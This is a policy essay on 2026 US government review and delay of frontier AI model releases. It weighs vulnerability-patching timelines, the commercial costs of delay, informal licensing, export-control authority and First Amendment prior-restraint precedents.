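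As far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. Most of the flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them before attackers could exploit them. The count isn't enough to establish which explanation is right, and it leaves out attacks that nobody detected.

### Thirty days against ninety

A 30-day delay is short compared with the time software companies customarily allow for repairing a flaw. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and waits 90 days before telling the public. If a repair comes sooner, the finder usually waits about another 45 days so that users can install it.

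Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, which is well within 30 days, but the real average is probably much longer. When Anthropic published that figure, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and the average leaves out slow repairs that were still unfinished. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that in November some serious flaws had already passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic disclosing them.

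Suppose that maintainers patch half of all known flaws in h days, then half of the remainder in the next h days, and so on. The share still open after t days is

open share = 2^(−t/h)

Anthropic's dashboards allow a rough estimate of h. At the first count, on 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws. By 2 November, 164 days later, maintainers had patched 629 flaws in total. Even if all 629 were from that first batch, 61% of the batch would still have been open, which gives an h of about 227 days.

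| Time to patch half | Open after 14 days | Open after 30 days | Open after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 23% | 1% |
| 30 days | 72% | 50% | 13% |
| 90 days | 90% | 79% | 50% |
| 227 days | 96% | 91% | 76% |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic probably doesn't count every patch and some of the reports were mistaken or duplicates and never needed one. If a third of the May reports needed no patch, h would fall to about 127 days. That is still longer than the customary 90 days, and more than four-fifths of the flaws would still be open after 30 days.

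A short delay can still reduce the danger by more than the percentage of flaws fixed, because maintainers can repair the worst flaws first. If a tenth of the flaws carry most of the danger, fixing those in a month would be a large gain. A delay could also give organisations time to disconnect old systems and strengthen their logins, which protects them even against flaws nobody has found yet.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadlines for maintainers to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. Anthropic will usually wait another 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. In a fairly quick case, where Anthropic reports a serious flaw on 1 January and the maintainer releases a patch on 15 January, the full details will come out on about 14 February,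 44 days after the report.

Anthropic's reason for the new deadlines is that other models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping them secret for 90 days is no longer safe. The change does not mean that repairs have become three times faster. Patches also create urgency, because a model can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it closes. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that the time between a patch and a working attack is shrinking. The National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within "hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

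### When the head start ends

An attacker can catch up with defenders by getting past a released model's safeguards or by using an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

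Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between early August and early November. This estimate is rough because the gap varies from model to model. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, and found that it still trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

Four months is enough for defenders who work quickly. If they patch half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, only 6% are still open when the open-weight models arrive. At the slow rate from Anthropic's dashboards, 69% remain open after four months and 52% after seven. Adding 30 days at that rate would close only another 5 or 6% of the flaws. Paying more people to review reports and write patches would probably achieve more than a longer delay.

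Another company can end the exclusivity even sooner by releasing a comparable model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level cyber tasks in AISI's tests, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI published those results within about a month of Glasswing's launch. Attackers did not gain a full equivalent of Mythos, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was weaker at long attacks with many steps. But holding back one company's model helps defenders much less when a rival has released one that is nearly as good.

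Defenders can also keep an advantage after the public release. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that lets vetted security teams use its strongest models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. This gives those teams a better tool for as long as the public safeguards hold, without delaying anyone else's access.

The 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 may shorten the head start, because they come before the partner stage. If open-weight developers need four months to catch up regardless of what American companies release, a month in which only officials have the model uses up a quarter of the time defenders could have had. The loss would be smaller if those developers learn mainly by copying public models, because a later release would then slow them too. Officials could avoid most of the loss by testing the model while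 the partners use it to look for flaws.

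## What a delay of days or weeks costs

While officials test a finished model, the developer cannot sell it and most people cannot use it. Mowshowitz thought the White House had handled GPT-5.6 terribly, but he called the first few weeks of such a process "mostly 'free'" because other launch work takes that long anyway. He saw some advantage in the extra time, since many releases feel rushed. He considered delay beyond the first few weeks dangerous, and he expected delays of months to reduce the American lead.

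Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, suggested a similar limit. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) quotes him as wanting reviews to finish within "a few days or a few weeks". He warned that "a bloated bureaucracy" would hurt America in the AI race, but neither man gave figures.

### Why a few weeks might cost almost nothing

Development continues during the wait, so delaying one release need not delay the next. A review can also run while the developer prepares for launch. If a developer needs 21 days to finish its safeguards and secure enough computing power, and officials start a 30-day review on the same day, the review delays the release by nine days, rather than the 30 it would add if officials started only after the developer had finished.

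A short delay makes users wait for a fairly small improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. The frontier was therefore rising by about two points a month, or a little under one point in 13 days. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 158.6, with a confidence interval from 156.4 to 165.9, so a one-point difference between two models is well within the margin of error. New leading models now arrive more often but improve on their predecessors by less, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

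A delay affects some users much more than others, because models improve in steps and some work needs the full improvement. A researcher whose problem is slightly too hard for GPT-5.5 may make no progress on it during a 13-day delay, while someone who uses the model to tidy up emails loses almost nothing. Even a small average loss could add up to a large total across hundreds of millions of users.

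### Dean Ball's reply

In *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, which Willison (2026) quoted on 26 June, Dean Ball argues that even weeks of delay are expensive for developers. He says that frontier models cost an enormous amount to train and that developers recover a significant part of this in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. He adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to practically the whole world. In his view, nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve 100 government-approved companies.

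Before he wrote this, Ball had announced that he was joining OpenAI, whose model the government was then holding back. He kept the freedom to write publicly about AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, but OpenAI stood to gain if officials accepted his argument.

The point about data centres is an objection to a lasting restriction, since investors in them care about sales over many years. A 13-day preview hardly affects those sales unless investors take it as a sign of further restrictions. Any delay, however, can make it harder to recover training costs. If a developer recovers its costs evenly over three months and the end of that period is fixed, a 13-day delay removes 14% of the period and a 30-day delay removes a third.

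### How much of a lead a delay takes away

The end of the period depends on when a better model appears. Epoch AI counted the days from the release of each top-scoring model to the release of the next. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, had a median time at the top of about seven weeks.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 January and would lead for 49 days, until a rival overtook it on 19 February. If officials delay only this developer by 13 days, it releases on 14 January and leads for 36 days, losing 27% of its lead. If they also delay the rival by 13 days, the rival's model arrives on 4 March and the developer still leads for 49 days. Delaying only the developer by 30 days would remove 61% of its lead, and after a two-month delay its model would never lead.

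So Ball's argument is strong when officials delay one company but not its rivals, and much weaker when they delay everyone equally. Even in the uneven case, seven weeks probably understates how long a company stays ahead, because Epoch tracks the leading model, not the leading company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days. Thirteen days is only 7% of that. Epoch also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even the half point by which GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5.

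OpenAI was in a better position in June 2026 than one would expect from the 27% figure. In Epoch's data for that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 points, against 161.0 for Anthropic's Fable 5. So, at least at first, OpenAI was waiting to replace its own best product, while its closest rival was worse off because Fable 5 was offline until 1 July. The delays were still uneven, since there is no report that officials asked Google to hold anything back that month.

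Time at the top is also only a rough guide to money. During a delay, the developer goes on selling its older model, so it loses only the extra profit that the new one would have brought:

loss = D × (p_new − p_old)

A delay costs a developer the difference between its daily profits with the new model and the old one, multiplied by the number of days. For example, a hypothetical developer makes $10 million a day with its old model and would make $12 million a day with the new one. Over a 13-day delay, it would have made $156 million with the new model but still makes $130 million with the old one, so it loses $26 million. The loss is larger if customers move to a rival during the delay and stay there, which is the danger when a delay applies to one developer but not its rivals.

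Equal delays also cost developers money, because everyone's revenue arrives later although they have already paid for the training. If better models cause revenue to double every year, a permanent 13-day lag lowers revenue on any given day by about 2.4%, and a 30-day lag lowers it by about 5.5%. These are considerable sums in a large industry, but they are much smaller than the loss of a quarter of a model's best weeks.

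### Open-weight and Chinese rivals

American officials can delay some developers but not all of their competitors. The August framework reportedly leaves out open models, and the US government does not control when a Chinese company releases one.

Epoch AI found that frontier models had a four-month lead over open-weight models. A 13-day delay removes 11% of that lead, and a 30-day delay removes a quarter. Mowshowitz compared American companies with Chinese ones, counting both open and closed models, and put the Americans roughly nine months ahead. He reckoned that two months of release procedures would leave them seven months ahead, which he thought was enough. His nine-month estimate may be too high, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

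| Lead | Length | Share lost to a 13-day delay | To a 30-day delay | To a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the next top model, median (Epoch) | 7 weeks | 27% | 61% | All of it |
| Over open-weight models, average (Epoch) | 4 months | 11% | 25% | 50% |
| Over Chinese models, average (Epoch) | 7 months | 6% | 14% | 29% |
| Over Chinese models (Mowshowitz) | 9 months | 5% | 11% | 22% |

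*How far behind are open models?* points out that the open-weight figure depends on the choice of benchmarks and on whether one looks forward from a closed model's release or back from the date an open model matched it. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached the level of OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after OpenAI released it. Those 4.3 months could count as the lead in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or as the lag when R1 caught up. A developer deciding whether it can tolerate a delay needs to know how long its new model will stay ahead, which nobody can measure until an open model has caught up.

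Executive Order 14409 covers models based on their cyber capabilities, so the lead in those capabilities is the most relevant to the order. It seems to be longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis from October 2026 that puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That is near the upper end of the range AISI found in the summer for the earlier GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If the lead is six and a half months, a 30-day delay removes about 15% of it.

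Andrew Curran, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted, predicted that Chinese models would immediately start to close the gap if every American release went through a slow, staggered rollout. Such rollouts would narrow the gap between released models, but only once and by the length of the delay, and they would not change the gap between the developers' internal models.

By July, when he was already working at OpenAI, Ball was also arguing that open-weight models discourage investment. cloudmagazin (2026) reports his reasoning that nobody will pay billions for the next training run if a free model quickly matches the result. On this view, a delay is harmful because it shortens a lead that is already too short. But companies kept building the data centres that Ball describes even though, according to Epoch, open-weight models were only about three months behind in October 2025 and four months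 behind in May 2026. A 13-day delay to a single release seems unlikely to deter them. A two-month delay to every release might, since it would halve a four-month lead.

### What GovAI found in Europe

For years, Europeans have had to wait for some American models, mostly for reasons unrelated to security reviews. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the most systematic evidence on how often this happens. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Using the US release as the baseline, the researchers counted the models that a company released later in the EU or the UK, or never released there, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

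The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI lists 68 cases in total, which is about 18% of the 375 releases, so the researchers seem to have counted a model held back in both places as two cases. They tentatively name regulation as the main cause in 56 cases, or 82%. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. These nine cases give some support to Mowshowitz's point that launches take time anyway.

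Data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data, was the main regulatory barrier. It affected images, audio and live video more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period.

The EU had more cases of delay than the UK, even though their data protection laws are broadly the same. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. Delays also became rarer over time, perhaps because the rules became clearer, although GovAI suggests that the companies' growing commercial incentives may have contributed. This is only indirect evidence about American reviews, but it suggests that companies hold models back partly because they don't know what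 a regulator will want. They could easily face the same problem under a framework that the White House has not published.

The longest delay to a leading model was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in the EU. That exceeds the median lead on Epoch's index, but EU developers could build on the model from the day of its American release. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

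These figures measure how often companies delayed models, not what the delays cost. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) presents the study as evidence that EU rules are stalling AI adoption, but a count of releases cannot establish that. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the public record of why a model came late may partly reflect the company's own account, which can make a regulator look worse than it was. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, concluded more modestly that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules.

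### Costs that revenue does not show

GovAI found no public model that companies delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. However, companies released several models, including Mythos, only to selected organisations, and Fable 5 was recalled in June. The researchers conclude that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation.

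A short delay can affect foreign users long after it ends. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that foreign partners had long feared the Americans would switch off the models when they got angry, and that export controls imposed with "about 90 minutes' notice" confirmed this fear. A bank in Seoul or Paris that shares the fear may choose a somewhat weaker open-weight model because it can run that model on its own computers. Its American supplier would then lose the bank's business for years because of a 19-day interruption. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter noted that Europe and Taiwan would have very different incentives if only Americans could use the best models.

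American businesses also lost access to Fable 5, which Ball called the first time that AI users had gone backwards in capability. A company that has been through this once has reason to keep a second model ready and test its software on both, and that expense will continue after the first model returns. A delay before release does not create this expense.

Uncertainty about the length of a delay affects both kinds of case. In late June, Mowshowitz cited a prediction market that gave a 14% chance that the government would lift the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 by 30 June. The government lifted it that day. If people betting money on the outcome did not expect this a few days beforehand, a company that depended on the model could hardly have planned for it.

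A business has to plan for the longest delay it thinks likely, not the average. If a review might take anything from five to 30 days, a software firm launching a product built on the new model has to announce a date 30 days out to be sure of keeping its promise to customers, even if most reviews take two weeks. A fixed delay of three weeks would suit the firm better. Officials could therefore reduce the cost of a review by announcing when it will end, even without making it shorter.

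A limited release also gives the chosen partners a head start. That is the purpose of the scheme when they are defending hospitals or power stations, but ordinary businesses gain at the expense of competitors who have to wait. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, objected that early access under Project Glasswing had gone to firms already large enough to be included, such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and that the head start helps only if it also reaches organisations that could not already afford protection. A lead of 13 days on one model may not matter much, but if the same 20 companies get every new model first, a start-up that competes with one of them will be behind at every release.

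### One delay and a permanent queue

The June delays were unexpected, so they probably cost more per day than delays from a routine review would. Developers who expect a review can hand over the model while still preparing the launch, announce a realistic date and warn their customers. In the earlier example, the same 30-day review led to both the nine-day delay and the 30-day delay.

Routine reviews can also create a queue. In a hypothetical example, a testing team needs 30 days per model and can test only one at a time, while developers finish six models in three months, the pace Neil Chilson described, or one every 15 days. The first model waits 30 days. The second arrives while the team is still testing the first, so it waits 45. The sixth waits 105 days, which is longer than any model since GPT-4 has led Epoch's index. At this pace, the wait grows by 15 days with each new model. With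 a second team, every model would wait only 30 days. Even doubling CAISI's small budget would probably cost little compared with the sales at stake.

If officials respect the 30-day cap in Executive Order 14409, no such queue can form before the partner stage, and an overloaded team will test each model less thoroughly instead of holding it longer. A queue could still form during the partner stage, which has no time limit.

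Castro, who leads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that a permanent system would also change what companies compete over. If a company needs permission for each release, he says, shifting political judgements can delay or reshape its products. He asks how the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would have gone if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases. He argues that companies would put more effort into their standing with regulators and less into their technology, investors would become more cautious, and foreign developers would face fewer constraints.

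Castro's example of a slow review is the approval of new aircraft, which takes five to nine years, so it is weak evidence about a 30-day limit. He also favours voluntary testing by CAISI and wants Congress to give the centre more money. But he opposes requiring developers to ask for permission, and a developer that depends on officials' goodwill to release its next model is burdened by that requirement even when each review takes only a week.

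## When voluntary review becomes informal licensing

A disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 means that nothing in its section on model review authorises a licensing requirement, so a developer that never submits a model breaks no rule. Critics say that the United States still has informal licensing, meaning that a developer in practice needs the government's consent to release a model although no law requires it.

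Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a directive under export-control law to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had to comply, and anyone who wilfully violates that law can go to prison for up to 20 years. OpenAI could refuse to limit the release of GPT-5.6, because the White House only asked it to. But the request came less than two weeks after the Anthropic directive. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best product in one evening, and could reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused.

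No developer is known to have refused such a request, so nobody has seen what refusal costs.

### The case that a licence exists in practice

Dean Ball predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI announced its limited preview, he wrote that the programme was a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He thought the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

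The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar case from the left. Adam Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But officials now influence what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and he argues that these powers together work like a licence. He reads the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model. He also cites the Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for GPT-5.6.

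The Cato Institute, which opposes licensing in any form, calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than a formal one. A drug regulator must at least decide on technical grounds, under powers that Congress has defined.

Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5 before launch and lost the model anyway. This contradicts Cato's further claim that the Fable case shows what happens to companies that do not submit to testing. Under a formal scheme, Anthropic would have had a licence, and the government would have had to explain why it was revoking it.

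All three arguments rest mainly on the two June episodes. The first was a formal order under an existing statute, so the evidence for informal licensing in the strict sense is the delay to GPT-5.6 and whatever developers have inferred from it. This is weak evidence for a permanent system, although it is what we would expect to see in the early months of such a system.

### The White House's answer

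A White House official told CNBC in July that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). This could be literally true if officials only tell a developer whether they still have concerns. But if the developer will not release the model until officials say they have none, that statement has the same effect as an approval.

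David Sacks defended the order on different grounds. He said that cutting the government's access from 90 days to 30 let companies take part without delaying releases, and that the order was meant for leaps in cyber capability like Mythos, not for every new version of a model. A company may also have its own reasons to cooperate; OpenAI, for example, sells to the government.

The better defence of informality is that it is faster. Officials had no rules ready when Anthropic announced Mythos in April. A statute could have taken years, and an ordinary regulation often takes more than a year, since agencies must usually publish a draft and open it to comment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that this procedure may be too slow for AI. Officials can make a request by telephone in a day. Conner himself concedes that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model,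 and that another administration might have done much the same to Anthropic.

This was a good argument in June, but it was weaker by December, eight months after the Mythos announcement, because officials had had time to write public rules. Acting quickly also does not require keeping the reasons secret afterward. The Commerce Department could have published its reasons for the Fable directive as soon as it lifted the controls.

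### Requirements that nobody can state

Ball's chief complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to pass. In his view, the administration did not know what safeguards would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, found that on 29 July, three days before the deadline, basic questions were still open, including how the review would work, which models counted and whether it was truly voluntary.

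The classified benchmark makes this worse. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that federal agencies usually let the public comment on the standards they set, but the public gets no chance to comment on these criteria.

Officials could publish the threshold, the consequences of crossing it and the review procedure while keeping the test questions secret. They have a reason to hide the questions, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's who welcomed the order and was less worried about licensing, suggested that the NSA write its own confidential test and let anyone submit a model to it.

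The framework completed on 1 August might answer some of these questions, but it is not public. The White House previewed it to a selected group of companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right then wrote to ask for its publication, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains.

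The hidden text may well set firm limits on officials. But those limits would do little to help a developer that had never read them, and neither Congress nor the press could tell if officials ignored them.

### No deadline, no reasons, no appeal

The order caps the government's access at 30 days before the partner stage. It sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for officials to give their views on the partners. A developer could in theory wait weeks to learn whether its model is covered before the 30 days began.

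The order does not require written reasons either. Cato complains that the government justified the Fable directive with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation, and that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. Much of this account comes from Anthropic.

Private negotiation was at least fast. Anthropic had Fable 5 back after 19 days, and a formal appeal could easily have taken longer. Many large companies would probably prefer a meeting with the Commerce Secretary to a hearing, but a start-up with no contacts in Washington would be better off with the latter.

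Written reasons could also shorten later delays. Anthropic's new classifier apparently satisfied officials in June. If the Commerce Department had explained what the classifier had to achieve, without describing the attack, OpenAI and Google could have prepared something similar before submitting their next models. Without an explanation, each developer has to work out the standard during its own review.

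### Favour, punishment and early access

The government had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Pentagon began the dispute that led to the company's supply-chain designation. Anthropic then became the only company the government ordered to withdraw a model. Conner sees a pattern in these events and imagines worse cases. A president could hold up one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested, or give a new model to only one party's national committee before an election. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release.

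There is no public evidence that any of these hypothetical abuses has happened. The June record is also consistent with an honest concern about security. Anthropic had the most capable cyber model, officials restricted OpenAI two weeks later even though OpenAI had better relations with the administration, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted out of hostility or caution because the government gave no reasons. This is a drawback of secrecy even if every official acted in good faith.

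Officials have more direct influence over early access. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen its partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. The reported control goes further than the order, under which developers and officials are supposed to choose the partners together.

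Google and Anthropic both widened access for security teams in October, but their programmes mostly concern models that the public already has, so we can learn little from them about who picks the first users of an unreleased model. Publishing the selection criteria, and later the names of those selected, would make favouritism easier to detect.

### Developers left out of the room

Stan, citing Semafor, reports that the White House generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the conversations about the framework. This may not matter yet for some of them, because the framework reportedly doesn't cover open models and few small companies could build a model near the threshold.

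But a voluntary framework could affect developers outside it in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. Ropes & Gray likewise expects voluntary frameworks with many participants to become standards of care. If a hospital sued a small developer after someone used the developer's model in an attack, the hospital's lawyers could argue that careful developers submit their models for review and follow the framework. The small developer would have trouble following the framework because it was not allowed to see the rules.

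### Who controls the testers

A credible test result would answer some of these worries, but the public has seen fewer results since the order. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. They had already made CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing and the entire administration was working closely together.

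The agencies finished the framework in August, but CAISI's regular reports did not resume. That month, members of Congress began asking why. The missing reports matter most for the American models that officials hold back.

The administration also reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before AISI does. The order's timetable could have the same effect, since it gives the government access before any other trusted partner. AISI is the main source of public results. If it has to wait for American agencies, it will have less time to produce those results, or will produce them after the public already has the model.

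Control of CAISI has moved towards the White House in stages. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report by The Information. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to help manage the centre. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

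In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the agency's article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

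The arrangement creates a conflict of interest because Cairncross and Kratsios, who run the two offices that reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, would also supervise the people whose tests are supposed to justify a delay. A tester who thought a delay unnecessary would have to contradict their own boss, and the public would probably never hear about the disagreement. There is no evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

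### What export-control law covers

The Commerce Department's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad, or to share certain technology with a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. It can also impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. The June directive looks like an order of this kind, which would explain why it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

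These powers do not let the department stop an American company from selling an ordinary commercial product to Americans in the United States. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Export controls would not have given the government a legal basis for keeping GPT-5.6 from the American public.

It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. A customer of Fable 5 sends a request and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. In guidance going back to 2009, the Commerce Department generally did not treat remote use of software as an export, because the customer never receives a copy. The government could argue that a model's replies may contain controlled technology, such as a working attack on a particular system. No court has decided whether letting a foreigner use an AI model over the internet is an export.

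A company that went to court would face obstacles. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. Companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute that authorizes it. The GPT-5.6 delay would also be hard to challenge because courts normally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and a request has none.

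A standing system would need a firmer legal basis. Mark and Scher argue that an agency could not license AI models without new legislation, because the major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A single export order might survive this objection, but a general rule that no frontier model reaches the public without clearance probably would not. Such a rule would be hard to challenge, however, if it were never officially adopted.

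### Whether releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment limits government restrictions on speech, so the constitutional questions depend on whether a model, or access to one, counts as speech. The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s, the government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court found that the code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional for source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

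Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the billions of numbers the model learns in training. Source code can explain an idea to another programmer, but almost nobody can read anything in a list of weights. They think the First Amendment probably also protects text that a person creates with a model. In 2001, a federal appeals court treated a program for copying DVDs as speech but allowed the government to restrict it because of what the program did. A judge could reason the same way about a model that breaks into computers.

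A First Amendment argument is also harder to make for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because their developers sold access to a service and did not publish the models. A developer that publishes open weights has a better claim to be communicating something, but it has less reason to sue because the framework reportedly doesn't cover open models.

No court has ruled on whether a model's weights are speech, or on whether the government may delay a model's release. In a 2025 case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that a model's output is speech.

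### What the courts require of a censor

If releasing a model is speech, a government bar on releasing it is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with great suspicion. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. The classic kind, such as an order forbidding a newspaper to print a story, is lawful only if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. An administrative restraint requires a permit before publication, and courts accept it more readily if the procedure is fair. Mark and Scher expect limits on releasing models to be administrative restraints, and think courts would probably allow them.

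The leading case on fair procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have licensed it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censorship procedure gave too little protection against a wrongful refusal.

| What *Freedman* requires | The American review in 2026 |
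|---|---|
| A short, fixed limit on any restraint before a court rules | 30 days before the partner stage, with no published limit afterwards |
| The censor goes to court and proves its case | The developer would have to sue |
| A prompt final decision by a judge | No special procedure |

Later cases give some idea of how short the limit must be. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days to pass before the city had to go to court. In 1971 it accepted 14 days for customs officers to begin a case over imported pictures, and another 60 for the court to finish it. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 and the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 both fall between the 14 days accepted and the 50 rejected. Length alone might not make such a delay unconstitutional, but the customs officers had to go to court by the end of their 14 days.

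*Freedman* may not apply even if models are speech. In a 2002 case about permits for events in a Chicago park, the Court held that a scheme that applies regardless of the content of speech doesn't need these safeguards, but does need adequate standards to guide officials and the possibility of court review. The government would argue that it considers only whether a model can hack computers, not what opinions the model expresses. But an unpublished framework would have difficulty meeting even this easier test, since a judge could hardly find the standards adequate without seeing them.

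Developers could also make a due process claim, which does not depend on speech. The Fifth Amendment entitles people to fair treatment before the federal government takes their liberty or property. Mark and Scher consider the risk from such claims small, but they advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Anthropic's claim would probably have been stronger than OpenAI's, because Anthropic lost a product it was already selling.

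### Pressure without an order

A government cannot always escape these rules by asking instead of ordering. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. The distributor in the case stopped selling the books, although no law required him to. The Supreme Court observed that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" and held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

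The Supreme Court applied the principle more recently in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association claimed that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately offered to go easier on an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with the NRA. The Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. To decide whether an official threatened to use government power to punish or suppress speech, judges must consider the whole context, including the official's power over the company, the wording of the message and whether the company understood it as a threat.

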